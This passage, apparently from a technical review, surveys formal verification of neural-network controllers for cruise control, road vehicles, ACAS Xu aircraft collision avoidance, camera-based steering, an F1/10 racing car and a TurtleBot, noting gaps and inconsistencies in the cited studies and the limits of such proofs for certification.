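| Aircraft collision avoidance | At least 500 ft apart horizontally when at the same altitude | All encounters that begin out of range | No |
| Camera-based steering | Steering value at most 0 in left bends | Images that a generative model can produce | No |
| Small racing car | At least 0.3 m from the walls | A 20 cm wide strip in mid-hallway | Yes |
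| TurtleBot robot | No contact with obstacles | The robot's current state | No |

### Adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control keeps the speed the driver has set and slows the car when the one ahead is too close. In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues trained three small ReLU networks to imitate a conventional adaptive cruise controller. Each network takes the car's speed, the relative speed of the car ahead and the gap D, and outputs an acceleration a.

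The first requirement is that −3 ≤ a ≤ 1 for every input in the box. A star-set tool proved this for all three networks in under a minute each. But a controller can meet this requirement and still cause a collision, for example by accelerating at 1 m/s² into the car ahead.

The other two requirements involve the safe gap G. If D ≤ G − ε, the car must not speed up, and if D ≥ G + ε, it must not slow down. With ε = 0, all three networks violate both requirements. This is unsurprising, because both requirements apply when D = G, so the network would have to output exactly zero there for every combination of speeds. With ε = 20 metres, only the deepest network satisfies the first requirement and only the smallest satisfies the second. The two shallower networks can therefore speed up even when the gap is at least 20 metres too short.

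It isn't clear which definition of the gap G the tool used. The text defines G as the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds plus 5 metres, but the printed inequalities use the relative speed of the two cars instead of the car's own speed. For two cars 6 metres apart, both travelling at 30 metres per second, the text gives G = 50 metres and the printed formula gives 5. If the calculations used the printed formula, the second rule forbids braking here, and a network that correctly braked would violate it.

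These rules concern one output at a time, so satisfying them doesn't prove that the car never crashes. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer describe a method that can prove this for a drive of any length, if the car ahead keeps a constant speed. They first use a theorem prover to show that a rule for choosing accelerations prevents collisions forever. Then they check that the network obeys this rule in every state the first proof covers. The second step involves only the network's inputs and outputs, so errors don't build up over time as they do with reachable sets.

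Such rules are usually not affine. For example, a car closing in on the one ahead at relative speed v, with maximum braking deceleration B, needs a gap of at least v²/(2B). Teuber and colleagues' tool encloses each curved boundary in linear pieces, passes the linear problems to an existing verifier, and checks any apparent counterexample against the exact rule. For cruise-control networks, the tool took 47 to 300 seconds to prove that a network obeys the rule or to list every region where it doesn't.

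### A car among other cars

Fan and colleagues model the car as a rectangle 3.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, rather than as a single point. Because the car's position and heading are uncertain, they use an octagon to enclose all the places it could occupy. The car stays on the road if every corner of the octagon satisfies y + 2.5 ≥ 0 and 2.5 − y ≥ 0, where y is the distance from the centre line. The octagon also must not overlap other vehicles' octagons.

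Fan and colleagues used a neural network to verify a car controlled by hand-written driving rules. They trained the network on a million examples from the star-set tool NNV to predict the next reachable set. The network takes about 0.1 seconds per step, compared with 10 seconds for NNV.

The network's predicted set can leave out states that the car can reach, so a check based on it could miss a collision. In tests with one car, the predicted set covered 98.6% of NNV's set of positions after one step and 95.1% after five. The verdicts from the network and NNV matched in all 100 random scenes with one car and all 100 with two. But for each type of scene, 100 matches are only enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the verdicts differ in at most 3% of cases.

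The safety check may also be too slow for the simulated car, which updates its state every 0.2 seconds and looks one second ahead. If that second consists of five steps, as in the accuracy tests, each check takes about half a second. When a check fails, the car brakes with its wheels straight, and the program does not check whether braking is safe.

The inequalities cover two real hazards, leaving the road and hitting another vehicle, but the model treats the car's mass and tyre stiffness as constant. A heavily loaded car or a wet road would require new training data.

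### Aircraft collision avoidance

For the ACAS Xu networks, Bak and Tran define a near mid-air collision as a horizontal distance ρ below 500 feet between two aircraft at the same altitude. The requirement ρ − 500 ≥ 0 keeps the intruder outside a circle, so the safe set is not a polyhedron. They consider every encounter that begins beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet, with the aircraft using ACAS Xu flying at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200.

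One method rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the networks. A program can then simply run the networks, whatever their size or design, on each grid point. The method divides the collision states into 1,267,200 groups and works backwards from each group to check whether any encounter could lead there.

The program usually found a collision within a minute, and replaying these encounters without rounding also led to collisions. In one, the aircraft flew too slowly to get out of the way. In another, it was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network's command turned it back. Bak and Tran point out that a common measure of these systems compares the number of near-collisions in simulations with and without the system, and that a system can score well on it even if it causes some collisions itself.

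Proving the rounded system safe for aircraft speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second took 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and the original system had a collision at 964.1 feet per second.

The proof checks the distance only once a second, but two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot circle in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say that standard techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

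They also compared their method with random simulation. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulations produced 17 collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million simulations. In 150 million simulations with a changing altitude difference, no collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, so random testing would probably have missed the collision at 964 feet per second.

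Claviere, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, worked forwards from the starting states and enclosed the system's motion between commands. They divided the starting states into 198,764 boxes, and split a box further when they couldn't prove it safe. They proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states. Some of the rest may also be safe, because the enclosures can include states the system never reaches. The most critical cases had an intruder aircraft approaching from the left.

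Related systems, such as the open-source VCAS, tell pilots to climb or descend rather than turn. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports a safety proof for VCAS. Teuber and colleagues say that earlier work had both proved and disproved the safety of such networks in special cases. They checked the full range of inputs for intruders in level flight and found the networks safe after two of the eight previous advisories they considered, "do not climb" and "do not descend". For each of the other six, they found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. In one example, the network reverses an earlier order to climb, and a near-collision follows six seconds later. When intruders were climbing or descending, they found counterexamples for the two safe advisories as well.

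Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer a simulated airship in the wind. The network performed very well on average, but they proved it unsafe in large parts of the input space, where only unlikely gusts would make it fail.

### Steering from camera images

Engineers can easily define a range for a physical input such as speed, and a speedometer shows whether the car is within it. Defining a set of allowed images is much harder. If the set is made by letting every pixel in a photograph of a bend vary slightly, it consists mostly of copies of that photograph with meaningless noise added. It also leaves out ordinary photographs of the same bend with the shadows in different places.

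Parameshwaran and Wang use a generative model to define the set of allowed images. They train the model to compress 5,120-pixel images from a driving simulator into eight numbers and reconstruct them. They collect the eight-number codes of images with similar steering commands, take the convex hull, and enlarge it slightly. The allowed images are those that the model reconstructs from points in this polytope. Joining the reconstruction network to the controller gives a single network with eight inputs, which α,β-CROWN can verify.

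The safe sets are intervals for the steering value u, such as u ≤ 0 for left bends or u between 0.1 and 0.4 for moderate right bends. Two controllers, NvidiaNet and ResNet18, met all five requirements on clean images, and each proof took less than a second. Verifying the pixels directly for two of the requirements took 3 to 5 seconds.

NvidiaNet failed the requirement for moderate right bends when brightness varied by 20%. ResNet18 met all five requirements with brightness variations of up to 40% but failed two at 50%, including the basic requirement to steer right in right bends. The results for motion blur are less clear, because ResNet18 failed at the strongest level according to the text but passed every test according to the table.

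It is also unclear how Parameshwaran and Wang sorted the images. They describe the labels as the simulator autopilot's commands, but their formula sorts the images by the output of the controller under test. If they used the formula, an image of a left bend that made the controller steer right would count as a right bend, and the verification would miss the mistake.

Even with correct labels, the proof covers only reconstructed images. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that replacing a real image with its reconstruction changes the steering value only slightly, and they aim for a change of about 1%. A positive safety level could absorb this error, as it could rounding error, but their requirement for left bends allows steering values up to zero, which leaves no margin.

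The proof also leaves out the car's motion, so a controller that steers left too weakly could pass and still leave the lane.

### A racing car in a real hallway

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, used a sensor that is easier to model than a camera. Their car, built for the F1/10 racing competition, carries a laser scanner (LiDAR) that measures distances along 1,081 rays. In a hallway with straight walls, each reading can be calculated as the distance to the wall divided by the cosine of an angle. A neural network turns the readings into a steering angle while the car drives at up to about 2.4 metres per second.

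The car must stay at least 0.3 metres from every wall. It starts in a 20-centimetre-wide strip in the middle of the hallway and drives for seven seconds, long enough to go round a corner. The reachability tool Verisig could handle networks with two layers of 128 neurons, but only about 40 rays. Near a corner, a ray may hit any of several walls, and each possibility needs its own analysis, so the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of rays. The neural network accounted for only about 10% of the computing time.

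Ivanov and colleagues then tested the verified controllers on the real car. They first covered all the reflective surfaces in the hallway, because reflected laser beams give wrong distances. The car drove safely about 90% of the time, and the remaining crashes came from LiDAR faults they couldn't eliminate. With the surfaces uncovered, it crashed more often. The researchers reproduced the crashes by adding similar faults to the simulator, but they couldn't train a controller that coped with these faults.

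The proof guarantees a level of at least zero, but the car hit a wall in about one run in ten, even under favourable conditions. A car that hits a wall has a level of −0.3 metres, so the real level in those runs was at least 0.3 metres below the guarantee. The verification may still be correct for its sensor model, which did not include reflections.

Cleaveland and colleagues, who studied the same type of car, give ways to bound this shortfall in advance. One uses limits on how fast the outputs of the plant, sensor and controller can change. The gap Δ between the simulated and real trajectories then satisfies a recursion of the form

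Δ(t + 1) = cΔ(t) + e,

where e is the largest new error per step. This can grow very quickly. With c = 1.1, e = 1 centimetre and ten steps per second, the bound after seven seconds is 79 metres, which is useless in a hallway. If the controller makes nearby trajectories converge, with c = 0.9 for example, the bound never exceeds 10 centimetres. But a reflected ray can be wrong by metres, which makes e itself large.

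Even an imperfect simulator can help engineers choose between controllers. Cleaveland and colleagues show that if one controller's risk in simulation is at least 2Δ lower than another's, where Δ bounds the gap between the simulator and the real system, the first controller is no riskier on the real system. They also give a tighter bound that treats the gap as random, but computing that bound requires real trajectories, which engineers could use to measure the risk directly.

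The racing car is the only system in the table with recorded hardware results for verified controllers. Tests of one small car in a hallway are not enough to determine how much certified safety levels overstate actual ones for road vehicles or aircraft, or whether better sensor models would eliminate the difference.

### Checking safety during operation

Unlike a proof before deployment, which has to cover every situation the controller might meet, a check during operation only has to cover the current one, but it must finish in time. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, tried such a check on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. A neural network had learned a left turn from 100 demonstrations without obstacles, and they then placed random obstacles in the robot's way.

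Every 0.2 seconds, the tool POLAR-Express computes a set containing all the states the robot could reach over the next few steps if the network stayed in control. If this set overlaps an obstacle, a simple backup controller takes over and circles the obstacle at a fixed distance. The program keeps checking the network and returns control to it once the overlap disappears.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, the robot got past one or several obstacles. Looking further ahead made it more cautious, with the backup controller in charge 27% of the time at a horizon of 10 steps and 32% at 30 steps. Longer horizons also took more computing time and loosened the enclosures. The robot's top speed is 0.22 metres per second, so it moves at most 4.4 centimetres between checks, while a car at 28 metres per second would move 5.6 metres.

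Yang and colleagues assume that the backup controller is safe, and they acknowledge that it could lead the robot into states from which the network can't recover. A full guarantee would require proving that both the backup controller and the switch between controllers are safe. The robot uses its laser scanner to locate obstacles, so the unsafe set depends on what the scanner detects. If the scanner misses an obstacle, a path through it will wrongly pass the check.

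*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a similar switching system for the F1/10 car, tested in simulation and on the physical car. The hardware trials are used to show that the checks need little computing power, not to establish whether the predicted levels match the measured ones.

### Evidence for certification

Claviere and colleagues, who include an engineer from the aerospace company Collins, explain that aviation engineers normally establish safety by setting requirements for the whole system, such as a catastrophic failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, then deriving a complete specification for each component and showing that the component meets it. Claviere and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for a neural network, because training examples specify its behaviour only at individual points, and training doesn't guarantee correct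 behaviour even there. They propose analysing the whole system instead. Their slides date from 2020, before the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the standards body ISO published guidance specific to machine learning.

Flight tests alone can't realistically show that a system meets a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the condition (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ requires about 11.5 billion independent flight hours without a failure, or 1.3 million years. The proof covers only 90.3% of starting states, so it also falls far short of the target unless engineers can show that the other 9.7% are safe or almost never occur.

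Bak and Tran suggest that rounding the inputs could make certification easier. If the deployed system rounds them exactly as in the proof, it behaves like a large lookup table, and engineers can check every entry that matters. Rounding usually makes the controller perform slightly worse, and it is practical only for a small number of inputs.

Demarchi and colleagues write that it is unclear whether learned controllers can pass the usual certification for car controllers. They expect formal verification to be one part of the evidence, alongside standard testing and careful control of how engineers design scenarios, collect data and train the network.
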